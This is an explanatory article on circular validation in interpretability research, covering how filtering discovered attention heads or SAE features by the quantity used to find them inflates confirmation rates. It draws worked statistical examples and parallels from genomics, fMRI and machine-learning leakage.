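# Circular validation: filtering discovered model components by the quantity used to find them

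## How a find-then-filter pipeline becomes circular

Circular validation is an error in which researchers test a finding against the same information that led them to it. In the study of neural networks, it tends to arise in two-stage pipelines. A network has too many parts to inspect by hand, so researchers first run a discovery step, which measures every part and returns a short list of candidates, and then a filter, which rejects some of them. They report the remaining candidates as confirmed. If the filter measures something that already determined which parts made the list, most candidates will pass, and passing adds little to what the discovery step established.

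### Components and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's units of study have changed. Researchers once inspected single neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or line length. By mid-2024, researchers were automatically extracting features from billion-parameter models.

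A "component" here is an attention head, a neuron, an SAE feature, or a group of these. Current language models are transformers, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) has a running vector that successive parts of the model read from and add to. An attention head is a part that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, with weights that determine which tokens it draws on. A neuron is a single unit that computes one number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each of the model's activations, which are vectors of intermediate numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large set it has learned. Each of those directions is an SAE feature. For the smallest model in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), each activation has 2,048 numbers and the set has 32,768 directions. A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour,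 and its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when it runs alone.

Researchers can find out what a component does by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and measuring how the output changes. The simplest replacement for that contribution is zero. But zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, so many researchers instead use the component's average over some reference prompts, or its value on another prompt. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the replacement value can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

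Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in a controlled way, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how far the output moves. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's contribution as the size of that movement, averaged over many pairs of prompts:

contribution(*n*) = | average over pairs of [ *L*(first run, with *n* copied from the second) − *L*(first run) ] |

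where *L* is any number that tracks the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the right answer.

### The same pipeline, broken in two ways

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small are used for copying. She shows the model four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and the model should produce the fourth. For each head, she records how sharply it attends to a single token, how much its output varies between prompts, and how much the model's loss (its penalty for giving the right word a low probability) rises when she ablates the head. She combines these measurements into a discovery score and selects the five highest-scoring heads. To filter them, she ablates each one again, keeps those whose removal raises the loss, and reports them as confirmed copying heads.

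This pipeline uses the ablation effect twice, first to help rank the heads and then to filter the top five. The five heads are therefore more likely to pass the filter, and how much more likely depends on the weight of the ablation effect in the ranking score. Heads ranked on ablation effect alone are almost certain to pass, but the advantage is smaller when it is only one of twenty descriptors in the score.

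Testing on new prompts does little to remove the circularity, because a head's ablation effect is mostly stable across prompts. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ranked all 144 heads on this task by their ablation effect on 100 prompts, took the top five, and ablated them again on another 100. The rankings from the two batches correlated at 0.974. On the second batch, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats (natural-log units) on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads, and none of 1,000 random sets matched the top five. This ruled out the possibility that the five heads were flukes of the first batch, and Huang claims only that the effect replicated. But with such stable rankings, the heads were bound to pass the second test, so the result isn't a second kind of evidence that they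 perform copying.

Huang also tested whether the damage was specific to copying by subtracting the heads' effect on arithmetic prompts from their effect on copying prompts. On this measure, the five heads' advantage over random sets had a p-value of 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun. Neither meets the conventional 0.05 threshold, even though one of the two terms in the subtraction is the quantity used to select the heads, which biased the test in their favour.

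A filter that reuses the quantity from the finding stage also fails to catch mistakes in how that quantity is measured. Huang had started from existing code that mistakenly zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output, taken after the model had mixed all the heads in that layer together. Its scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two sets of top five heads did not overlap. Huang did not run the later test on the faulty code's top five. But a pipeline that used that code in both stages would very probably have confirmed those heads on any number of new prompts, because the fault was in the code and not in the sample.

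Now suppose the researcher drops ablation effect from her descriptors and ranks heads by their attention patterns alone, but uses the same hundred prompts for the ranking and the ablations. Many of the 144 heads are null components, which play no part in copying. By chance, the batch includes some prompts on which one of these heads both attends sharply and nudges the model towards the right word. Those prompts help the head onto the list, then help it pass the filter. The fault is that both steps share data, which neuroscientists call double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) traces the harm to cases where the test result would depend on the selection criterion even if there were no real effect.

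Reusing the same data makes the effect look larger than it is, and the effect would shrink on new prompts. If the researcher uses new prompts but measures the same quantity, the measurement can be accurate, and her mistake is in what she concludes from it. Removing the head does raise the loss, but she already knew that because she used this effect to select the head.

| Ablation effect among the descriptors? | Prompts for the filter | Fault | Repair |
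|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | New | Shared quantity | Drop it from the descriptors, or filter by something else |
| No | Same as in discovery | Shared data | Run the filter on new prompts |
| Yes | Same as in discovery | Both | Both repairs |
| No | New | Neither | None needed |

Researchers in other fields draw a similar distinction. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, distinguish studies that fail to keep training and test data apart from studies that use an illegitimate predictor, such as a model that predicted hypertension partly from whether the patient took drugs for hypertension. Testing that model on new patients would not expose the problem, because their use of the drugs would also indicate the diagnosis. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of brain recordings, describes both repairs, which are to choose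 the regions by a different criterion or to keep the criterion and choose them on an independent dataset.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) uses the term "validation circularity" for the case with both faults, where the ablation experiments that found a circuit are reused to validate it. Changing only the prompts would make such a pipeline like Huang's, which is better but still uses the same quantity to find and validate components.

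It is easy to find careful studies that discover and filter components on the same data but with different quantities. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that tend to focus their attention on the same inputs. In each of five tests, Xu ablated the most clear-cut group and compared the damage with that from ablating random groups of equal size. Both stages used the same batch of 2,000 examples. The chosen groups passed in two models, but in a third, OLMoE, ablation improved the loss, even though the grouping had looked statistically sound. The filter was therefore able to reject a candidate, which can't be said of a filter that reuses the discovery quantity. Some of the measured damage may still be due to chance, though probably a modest amount with 2,000 examples, and rerunning the ablations on a new batch would settle this.

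*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) is a good example of a design with neither fault. Its protocol chooses which layer to intervene on by applying a criterion about the model's internal representations to a development split of 202 items, without using any intervention results. The intervention then runs on 1,616 separate test items, and the code closes the test split after three planned runs. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) likewise scores components by how strongly they interact with later parts of the model on 1,000 sentences, then measures the harm from cutting those interactions on held-out text. Within layers, scores and harm had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.90 for the two kinds of connection tested, an agreement that the design did not guarantee.

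The quantity used to filter components can also influence the search through a threshold, even when it is not one of the descriptors. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) selects heads that attend to the relevant token at least 50 times more than they would under uniform attention, then ablates them. Its descriptors include no ablation results, but the threshold of 50 came from an ablation sweep on one model, Pythia 410M, where removing every head above it reduced task performance to zero. The screen was therefore tuned to the filter for that model. Xu applied the same threshold to larger models, where the ablation could still have failed to confirm the selected heads.

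### Triage and evidence

Filtering twice by the same quantity can still be reasonable, and it is often the only practical way to work. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives the language model Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, each needing its own run of the model. Attribution patching, a shortcut based on gradients, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, but some of the estimates are bad. Kramár and colleagues therefore rank everything by these estimates, then run activation patching from the top of the list down to remove false positives. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that broad searches still rely on fast approximations in this way and reserve direct interventions for a short list.

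The first pass screens the components, and the second measures the same quantity more accurately. The result is roughly the list that patching every component would have produced, minus any components the first pass missed. This is a sound way to find the components with the largest patching effects.

Kramár and colleagues call their second pass "verification", which is fair as long as they mean that it verifies the estimate. The problem arises when a paper reports that one method found twelve heads and another independently confirmed eleven of them. If the shortcut is accurate, most of its top heads will pass whatever the heads do, so the eleven passes reflect the shortcut's accuracy. A reader can check for this problem by replacing "we confirmed the candidates" with "we measured the candidates again, more carefully". If the paper's conclusion no longer follows, it depended on evidence that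 the second pass did not supply.

### Where the noise comes from

Shared data does harm only if the measurements contain random error. That randomness comes from what researchers feed into the network and how they score its output. The trained network itself seems to add none. Asiaee (2026) states formally in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine every activation and the output. Huang reran all three of the study's configurations and got byte-identical result files, apart from the timestamp.

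The largest source is usually the prompts. A hundred copying prompts stand in for all the copying prompts one might have written, and another hundred would give a somewhat different average. For scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a standard bound on the number of prompts *n* needed to pin the average down to within ±ε, with a chance δ of being wrong:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the bound requires 738 prompts, while 100 prompts guarantee a margin of only about ±0.14. This is a worst-case bound. In Asiaee's experiments, methods that exploit low variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples than the version of the bound that allows for repeated checking. Even so, a ranking of 144 heads can depend on differences much smaller than 0.14.

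The choice of replacement activation is another source of randomness. An average depends on which reference prompts went into it, and an activation taken from another prompt depends on which prompt the researcher drew. Zero-ablation adds no randomness of this kind because the replacement is always zero, but it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and the resulting distortion recurs on every prompt.

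Some pipelines also use a language model as a judging model to grade outputs that have no single right answer. If its grades involve sampling, they vary between calls, and averaging repeated calls evens out the variation. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as one towards longer answers. When the same judge scores both stages, its bias affects both, much as Huang's faulty code would have done.

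Fresh data therefore requires new draws from every source that was random the first time. Rerunning the old code with the old seed reproduces whatever part of the result was due to chance. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* uses 200 of the 250 prompts in each of seven subject areas to find SAE features and holds back the other 50 from the start for evaluation. If a pipeline ablates by substituting averages, the researcher would also have to recompute those averages on new reference prompts, because the old ones would carry part of the first stage's error into the second.

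## How selection distorts the later test

The advantage a circular filter gives shortlisted components depends on how closely its measurement is related to the discovery score. In simple cases, this advantage can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic.

### Selecting from pure noise

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 null components, none of which has the property she is looking for. Their discovery scores are random draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so they differ only by chance. She keeps the top 5%, the 50 components that score above about 1.645.

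A standard formula gives the average score of those 50. For a cut-off *c*,

average score above *c* = φ(*c*) / (1 − Φ(*c*))

where φ(*c*) is the height of the bell curve at *c* and Φ(*c*) is the share of scores below *c*. At 1.645 the height is 0.103 and the share above is 0.05, so the average is 2.06. Fifty components with nothing to find in them now sit two standard deviations above the mean.

A stricter cut-off makes this worse. The average score is 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%, so a shortlist of 50 from 50,000 SAE features will look much more impressive than 50 from 1,000, even if both are entirely noise.

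Suppose the filter repeats the same measurement on the same data with the same cut-off. It produces the same 50 scores, so all 50 components pass. On fresh data the scores are new random draws, so each null component has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645, and about 2.5 of the 50 pass. The false-positive rate among these candidates is therefore 100% on the old data and 5% on fresh data, though the researcher might report it as 5% in both cases.

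Most filters fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *r* be the correlation, among null components, between the discovery score *S* and the filter quantity *Y*, with both on the standard normal scale. Then

*Y* = *r* × *S* + √(1 − *r*²) × *E*

where *E* is noise that has nothing to do with *S*. Among the selected components *S* averages 2.06 and *E* averages 0, so *Y* averages 2.06 × *r*. The share that passes comes from the joint normal distribution of *S* and *Y*.

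| Correlation *r* among null components | Average filter quantity of the selected 50 | Share above 1.645 | Passes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 10.5% | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 24.4% | 12.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.65 | 49.5% | 24.8 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 100% | 50 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 doubles the number of false passes. Such a correlation can come from shared prompts or from partial overlap between the two quantities. The correlation is also usually intermediate when a score combines several descriptors and the filter repeats only one of them.

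The pass rates also determine how strongly a pass suggests that a candidate is real. Suppose 90% of real candidates would pass the filter. At *r* = 0, a real candidate is 18 times as likely to pass as a null one, so a pass is strong evidence. The ratio drops to 3.7 at *r* = 0.5 and to 1.8 at *r* = 0.8. At *r* = 1, every candidate passes, real or null, so a pass is no evidence at all.

### Real effects and regression to the mean

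Selection also exaggerates effects that are real. Suppose each component's estimate is its true effect plus noise, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true effect is then a fixed fraction of the estimate:

expected true effect = estimate × (variance of effects) / (variance of effects + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. With both variances set to 1, the top 5% of components have an average estimate of 2.92, and the same components average 1.46 on fresh data. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme the second time. The components are the same, but selection favors those whose first estimates were too high by chance, and the errors in the second estimates average zero.

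Nearly all of these components have real effects in the right direction, but only about 24% would clear the original cut-off again. A researcher who reuses a discovery cut-off on new data should therefore expect many components to fail, and shouldn't conclude that those components have no effect.

Under the normal model, the fraction in the formula equals the correlation between estimates from two batches of equal size, so a researcher can measure it by running the discovery step twice. The rankings of Huang's heads correlated at 0.974 between batches, so if the normal model fits them, their effects would shrink by less than 3% on new prompts.

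Most searches include both null and real components. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 components are null, and the other 50 have true effects of 3 on a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 1.645 admits about 47 null components and 46 real ones. If the researcher then applies the same cut-off to the same data, all 93 pass, and about half of the components she counts as confirmed are null. If she applies it to fresh data, about 2 null components and 42 real ones pass. The null share falls to about 5%, but she loses about four real components.

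### What fresh data leave in place

In these examples a null component has a true effect of zero, so *r* falls to 0 on fresh data. In a real network, many null components have nonzero effects, because a component is null if it lacks the property claimed for it. Removing a head that plays no part in copying can still raise the loss, perhaps because the head helps with every kind of text. Ablation effects are mostly stable across prompts, so *r* stays high among such heads even on fresh data.

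The value of *r* depends on the claim. If the claim is only that removing a head raises the loss, null heads have no effect on the loss, so fresh prompts make *r* zero and a replication is a real test. If the claim is that the head performs copying, the null heads include every head that matters for some other reason, and *r* can be close to 1 on any data. The two measurements can be correlated because they use the same data, which correlates their noise, or because they measure the same quantity, which correlates their true values.

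### Testing clusters on the variable that formed them

Some pipelines sort components into clusters and then test whether the clusters differ. If the test uses a variable that was used to form the clusters, it will find a difference even when the data are pure noise.

Take 400 random values from the standard normal distribution, split them at the median, and compare the halves with a t-test, the usual test for a difference between two averages. Its statistic, *t*, is the difference divided by its standard error. For two random groups of 200, *t* lies between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases. Here the calculation goes as follows:

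- The upper half averages 0.798 and the lower half −0.798, a difference of 1.596.
- Each half has a standard deviation of only 0.603, because the split has cut off the other side of the curve.
- The standard error is 0.603 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.0603.
- *t* is 1.596 / 0.0603, or about 26.

The t-test is valid only if membership of a group has nothing to do with the values in it. Its standard error describes how much two averages would differ if the values were assigned to groups blindly. Splitting at the median breaks this assumption and increases *t* in two ways, by pushing the averages apart and by narrowing the spread within each group. With the original spread of 1, *t* would have been 16, and the narrowing raises it to 26.

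Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found the same failure with a standard clustering method. They generated 2,000 datasets of pure noise, each with 100 points in two dimensions, grouped the points in each dataset into three clusters, and used a conventional test to compare a random pair of clusters. The p-values were far too small. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) reports the same problem for k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) reports it for tests on one variable at a time. All three papers offer corrected tests.

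Biologists who study single cells routinely run into this problem because they cluster cells by gene activity and then test for genes whose activity differs between the clusters. *ClusterDE* quotes a warning in Seurat, a software package for this work, to treat the p-values with caution because the tested genes were also used to form the clusters.

Splitting the sample doesn't fix this problem. Gao and colleagues clustered one part of the data, assigned the remaining points to the nearest clusters, and ran the test on only those points. The p-values were still far too small, because each new point's own value determined which group it joined. In the median example, dividing 400 new values at the old median would again give a *t* of about 26.

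A researcher who clusters attention heads can measure the same heads again on new prompts while keeping each head in its original group, which this procedure does not allow. If the original values were noise, *t* will fall to around zero. If the heads differ in stable ways, *t* will stay large, even when they form one smooth range with no gap. The upper half of such a range really does differ from the lower half, but a cut anywhere in the range would have given a similar result, so a large *t* is not evidence that the network has two kinds of head.

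### The condition for a sound filter

A filter keeps its stated false-positive rate if a null component's discovery score gives no information about how it will do in the filter. The null components on the shortlist then pass as often as null components in general. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* uses this condition, called independence, to decide when researchers may use the same data twice. If they can demonstrate independence, they should use all their data for both steps, since splitting it would only weaken the test.

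For the discovery step to be useful, the score must also be associated with the filter quantity among real components. Otherwise the step discards real components as readily as null ones. *Identifying significant gene‐environment interactions* (2016) gives both parts of the condition for searches that screen genetic markers before testing them.

Two quantities can have zero correlation and still be dependent. Suppose the researcher ranks null components by the size of an effect, ignoring its sign, and then uses the same measurements to keep only effects above 1.645. Size and signed effect have zero correlation because large effects are as often negative as positive. But the top 5% by size all lie beyond ±1.96, so half of them pass the filter, whereas only 5% would pass if the two quantities were independent. The table's first row applies only because its two quantities are jointly normal,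 so zero correlation does imply independence there.

### Independent filtering in genomics

The best-known demonstration that researchers can benefit from filtering and testing on the same dataset comes from genomics. A typical study measures thousands of genes in two groups of patients and tests each gene for a difference. At a 5% threshold, 10,000 genes with no true difference would produce about 500 false positives, so researchers demand stronger evidence the more genes they test. Discarding unpromising genes first allows a milder correction, provided that the discarding doesn't bias the later tests.

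Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, tried this on samples from 79 people with leukaemia, 37 with a particular mutation and 42 with no visible chromosomal abnormality. For each of 12,625 genes, they calculated how much its activity varied across all 79 samples, ignoring which group each sample belonged to. They dropped the genes that varied least and ran t-tests on the rest. (Geneticists call the early discarding step the "filter". In a find-then-filter pipeline, the overall variance is the discovery score and the t-test is the filter.)

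Filtering genes by variance before testing produced up to 50% more discoveries than testing every gene. The milder multiple-testing correction can't account for the gain by itself, because discarding half the genes at random cut the discoveries roughly in half. The variance filter removed mostly genes that would have failed the test anyway.

The variance can do this without biasing the test because it ignores the group labels. If a gene is null, its 79 values are interchangeable, so the labels are effectively random. Shuffling them can change the t-statistic but not the overall variance. For independent, normally distributed null values, Bourgon and colleagues prove that the variance and the t-statistic are exactly independent. For a rank-based test, they need only assume that the null values are interchangeable. If a gene does differ between the groups, that difference adds to its overall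 variance, which creates the association that the discovery step needs.

A gene's average activity is also computed without the labels, so it is just as safe, but it was much less useful. Using it to drop more than a quarter of the genes led to fewer discoveries than dropping none. The measuring chips gave a wide range of readings even for inactive genes, so a low average was a poor sign that a gene was inactive. The average is a better guide with newer sequencing methods, which count molecules. *RNA-Seq workflow* recommends excluding genes with low average counts because the random variation in small counts hides any real difference. The usefulness of a discovery score can therefore depend on the instrument.

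### When the independence condition fails

Some plausible scores break the condition. One method that Bourgon and colleagues examine keeps genes whose average is high in at least one group, reasonably, since biologists want genes that are active in one group and silent in another. But a null gene can pass this filter because one group's average was high by chance, and the same chance difference makes the groups look different in the later test. Extreme test results therefore become much more common among the null genes that remain.

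Selection can distort the later test even when it ignores the labels. A researcher could cluster the samples into two groups without using the labels, score each gene by how much it differs between the clusters, and then test the high-scoring genes against the true labels. If some genes differ strongly between the true groups, the clusters will nearly reproduce those groups, so the score and the test will be almost the same calculation.

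Filtering by overall variance can be safe with one test but unsafe with another. A popular method called limma stabilizes each gene's variance estimate by using information from all the other genes. Removing the genes that vary least distorts that information. When Bourgon and colleagues simulated 5,000 null genes with two samples per group, combining this filter with limma produced too many small p-values.

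Unequal numbers of measurements can also distort the later test. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* considers selecting brain locations by their summed response to two conditions, A + B, and then testing the difference, A − B. In a balanced experiment with independent errors, the sum and the difference are unrelated. With fewer measurements of B, however, the average for B is noisier, so locations with a high sum tend to be those where B came out high by chance, which biases the difference downwards.

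Suppose a researcher averages each neuron's activation over 100 copying prompts and over 300 arithmetic prompts, ranks the neurons by the sum of the two averages, and filters for those more active on copying. If every prompt is equally noisy, the copying average has three times the noise variance of the arithmetic average. Among null neurons, the correlation between the sum and the difference of the two averages is the difference between their variances divided by the sum of their variances, (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. According to the table, 24% of the null neurons on her shortlist would then pass the filter instead of 5%. She can avoid this by ranking on the plain average over all 400 prompts, which weights every prompt equally and makes the correlation zero.

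### How much there is to gain

Van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, advised against two-step methods in general, which discard some genes before testing the rest. They simulated 1,000 datasets in which 20% of the genes truly differed between the groups, with the tests set to allow 5% of reported discoveries to be false. Discarding genes by the size of the difference between the groups led to more true discoveries, but it also raised the share of false ones above 5%, and that share grew as they discarded more genes. Discarding by overall variance or average signal barely affected the share of false discoveries, but using variance led to only slightly more true discoveries, and using signal usually led to fewer.

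Van Iterson and colleagues also discuss a published study of the yellow fever vaccine, which used the size of the difference to extend its list from 22 genes to 65, supposedly with 5% false positives. The study's researchers checked 33 of the genes by another laboratory technique and confirmed 26. Van Iterson and colleagues estimate that between 11% and 20% of the list were false positives.

They conclude that a score good enough to remove only noise must be associated with the test and must therefore bias it. The bias doesn't follow, because a score and a test can be associated across all genes, since genes with real effects do well on both, and still be independent among the null genes. Their own results for variance show little bias, as the independence argument predicts. Their doubts about the gain are better founded. The gain was up to 50% in one leukaemia dataset and close to nothing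 in their simulations, so a researcher can't assume that a score that avoids bias will also produce a gain.

They also propose a check in which the researcher shuffles the group labels, which removes any real difference, and reruns both steps. The p-values that remain after the discovery step should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 0, the score and the test are not independent among null genes. In their simulations, this check detected the bias from selecting by the size of the difference and found no such bias with the other two scores.

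The shuffling argument also applies to some interpretability pipelines. A researcher could rank neurons by how much their activation varies across a mix of copying and arithmetic prompts, then test whether their activation differs between the two kinds of prompt. For a null neuron, the prompt labels are arbitrary, as the patient labels are for a null gene, and she can shuffle them to check.

Filtering by ablation effect is harder to justify with a label-shuffling test. Suppose a researcher ranks heads by the size of their output and then measures how much the loss rises when she removes them. Removing a large vector will probably disturb the later layers more than removing a small one, whatever the head does, so null heads with large outputs would pass more often than other null heads. A plain ablation effect has no labels to shuffle, so she would have to estimate the null pass rate by ablating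 unselected heads with equally large outputs.

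## How large the error has been in other sciences

The size of the error varies between fields, and it is best documented in brain imaging. Brain imaging studies resemble find-then-filter pipelines because researchers measure a huge number of locations and then analyse a few closely.

### Decoding a task from random numbers

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A scan typically covers around 100,000 of them. Researchers often pick a region of interest, a set of voxels that respond to something, and run further tests on that region alone.

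Kriegeskorte and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, tried a common version of this on brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, reveals the object's category and which judgement the person is making. They kept every voxel in which any two conditions differed at p < 0.001, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the category and the judgement with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They got equivalent results when they put random numbers through the same analysis.

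The voxel selection used all the runs, including the test runs held out from classifier training. A voxel could therefore be selected because its noise happened to correlate with the conditions in both halves of the data. The classifier then learned this accidental pattern from one half and detected it in the other.

When Kriegeskorte and colleagues corrected the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The uncorrected analysis had given similar accuracies for the real effect and the spurious one.

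Strict statistics at the selection stage reduce the problem but do not remove it. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels, with a block of 100 that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They located the block by testing A against D, with a proper correction for the number of voxels tested, and found it in the right place. They then compared A with B inside the region they had found, using the same data. The true difference was zero, but the measured difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, and at the 1% level in 9. Some voxels at the edge of the region had been included because noise raised their response to A, and the same noise then made the response to A look larger than the response to B.

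A false-positive rate of 20% instead of 5% is bad, but much milder than 90% accuracy on random numbers. Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain that a region has to be one connected block, which leaves little freedom to fit the noise. Interpretability pipelines that pick individual heads or SAE features from anywhere in a network are closer to selecting scattered voxels, which leaves much more freedom.

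Kriegeskorte and colleagues also examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one analysis with this fault in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. The findings of those 57 papers are not necessarily false, because one faulty analysis was enough to count a paper even if its main claim rested on something else. The researchers could not measure how far off each result was.

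### Correlations above the ceiling

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from results that looked too good. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region. Another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a region's response to angry speech. Such values should be rare, because measurement error weakens any correlation:

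expected observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *A* × reliability of *B*)

Reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Vul and colleagues estimate that it rarely exceeds 0.8 for personality scales or 0.7 for fMRI. Even if a trait and a region's activity were perfectly correlated, studies should therefore observe a correlation of about 0.74 on average. A study of only 13 people could observe 0.88 by chance, so a single correlation above 0.74 doesn't prove an error. But Vul and colleagues collected 274 significant correlations from 55 articles, and a large number were above 0.74.

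They asked the researchers how they had calculated these numbers and got answers for 53 of the articles. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated the trait with every voxel separately, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. The vast majority of the implausibly high values came from these studies.

Vul and colleagues simulated the procedure on noise, with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels in each of 1,000 experiments. With 10 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to reach p < 0.01, so every voxel that passes has a high measured correlation regardless of its true correlation. Averaging the selected voxels cancels some of their remaining noise and raises the correlation further. They also correlated the temperature at an Alaskan weather station with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The average of the stocks that passed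 a high threshold had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

Selection can also produce a difference between groups. One study reported that activity in the insula, a region deep in the cortex, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the location for its correlation in men, so selection could inflate only the men's figure. Huang's comparison of copying prompts with arithmetic prompts favoured the selected heads in a similar way.

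In one of several replies published in the same issue of the journal, *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that these studies test every voxel once, against a threshold that allows for the number of tests. The correlation plotted afterwards only describes the result, they said, so there is no second test that could be circular. They accepted that such correlations are biased upwards but estimated the bias at about 0.12, based on Vul's own survey. Vul and colleagues had already warned against using the sound studies as a baseline, because small studies reach significance, and so tend to get published, only when their correlations are high.

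Lieberman and colleagues are right that a voxel passing a properly corrected threshold is evidence of a real correlation, but some studies got the correction wrong. The social rejection study claimed a false-positive rate below one in a million for each voxel. When Vul and colleagues simulated its settings on pure noise, a cluster of voxels passed in nearly every run. According to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, they later described this as a separate and more serious error, then known in only two papers.

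Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. The arithmetic supports this. With 20 subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.68 to reach p < 0.001, so a true correlation of 0.3 passes only if noise more than doubles it. With 100 subjects, the threshold is about 0.32. The two explanations are compatible, since noise inflates a correlation reported from the same data used to select it, and the sample size determines how much noise there is.

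Other replies questioned how much of this was new. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the argument overstated and its main points familiar to the field. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion”* (2009) treats the problem as ordinary selection bias, neither new nor unique to fMRI. The exchange did not overturn the claim that the correlations were inflated, but it produced no agreement on how much. The evidence that a given correlation existed at all depended on whether that study had set its threshold properly.

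### Choosing genes before the split

Geneticists had encountered the decoding error some years earlier. Several groups had reported that they could use the activity of a few genes to classify tissue samples, for example as cancerous or healthy, with almost no mistakes. They checked their rules by cross-validation, which means holding out some samples, fitting the rule on the rest, testing it on the held-out samples, and repeating until every sample has been held out. But they had already chosen the genes using all the samples.

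Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection Bias in Gene Extraction on the Basis of Microarray Gene-Expression Data*, reanalysed two published datasets, one on colon cancer and one on leukaemia. When the genes were chosen before cross-validation, the cross-validated error was close to zero. It was no longer close to zero when the genes were chosen anew in each round, using only that round's training samples.

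A rough calculation with invented data shows how strong this effect can be. If we measure 2,000 genes that are pure noise in two groups of 31 samples, and keep the 20 that differ most between the groups, the groups will differ by about 0.73 standard deviations on each of the 20, by the selection formula for normal scores. A rule that adds the 20 together, with signs to match, separates the groups by √20 × 0.73, or about 3.3 standard deviations. It misclassifies only about 5% of these samples, but would misclassify half of new patients. Cross-validating the rule on the original samples still gives an error rate close to 5%, because each held-out sample helped to choose the genes.

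The same thing can happen when researchers train a classifier on a model's activations. If they choose 20 SAE features using all their prompts and only then split the prompts into training and test sets, the test accuracy will be too high.

### Leakage in studies that use machine learning

Kapoor and Narayanan, whose survey of leakage supplied the hypertension example, found similar mistakes in many fields that use predictive models. Their 2022 preprint counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The 2023 journal version revised this to 294, and their online list later reached 648 papers in 30 fields. They compiled these totals from errors that other people had already reported, so the numbers partly reflect where researchers have looked for errors and can't be used to calculate an error rate.

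They divide leakage into eight types. Four are failures to keep training and test data apart: having no test set, preprocessing the two sets together, using both sets to choose variables (the gene-expression mistake), and leaving duplicates in both. The fifth is using an illegitimate predictor, a variable that reveals the outcome to be predicted. The other three concern test data that do not suit the claim. A forecasting study may test on events from before its training period, the test cases may be related to the training cases, or the test set may not represent the cases the claim is about.

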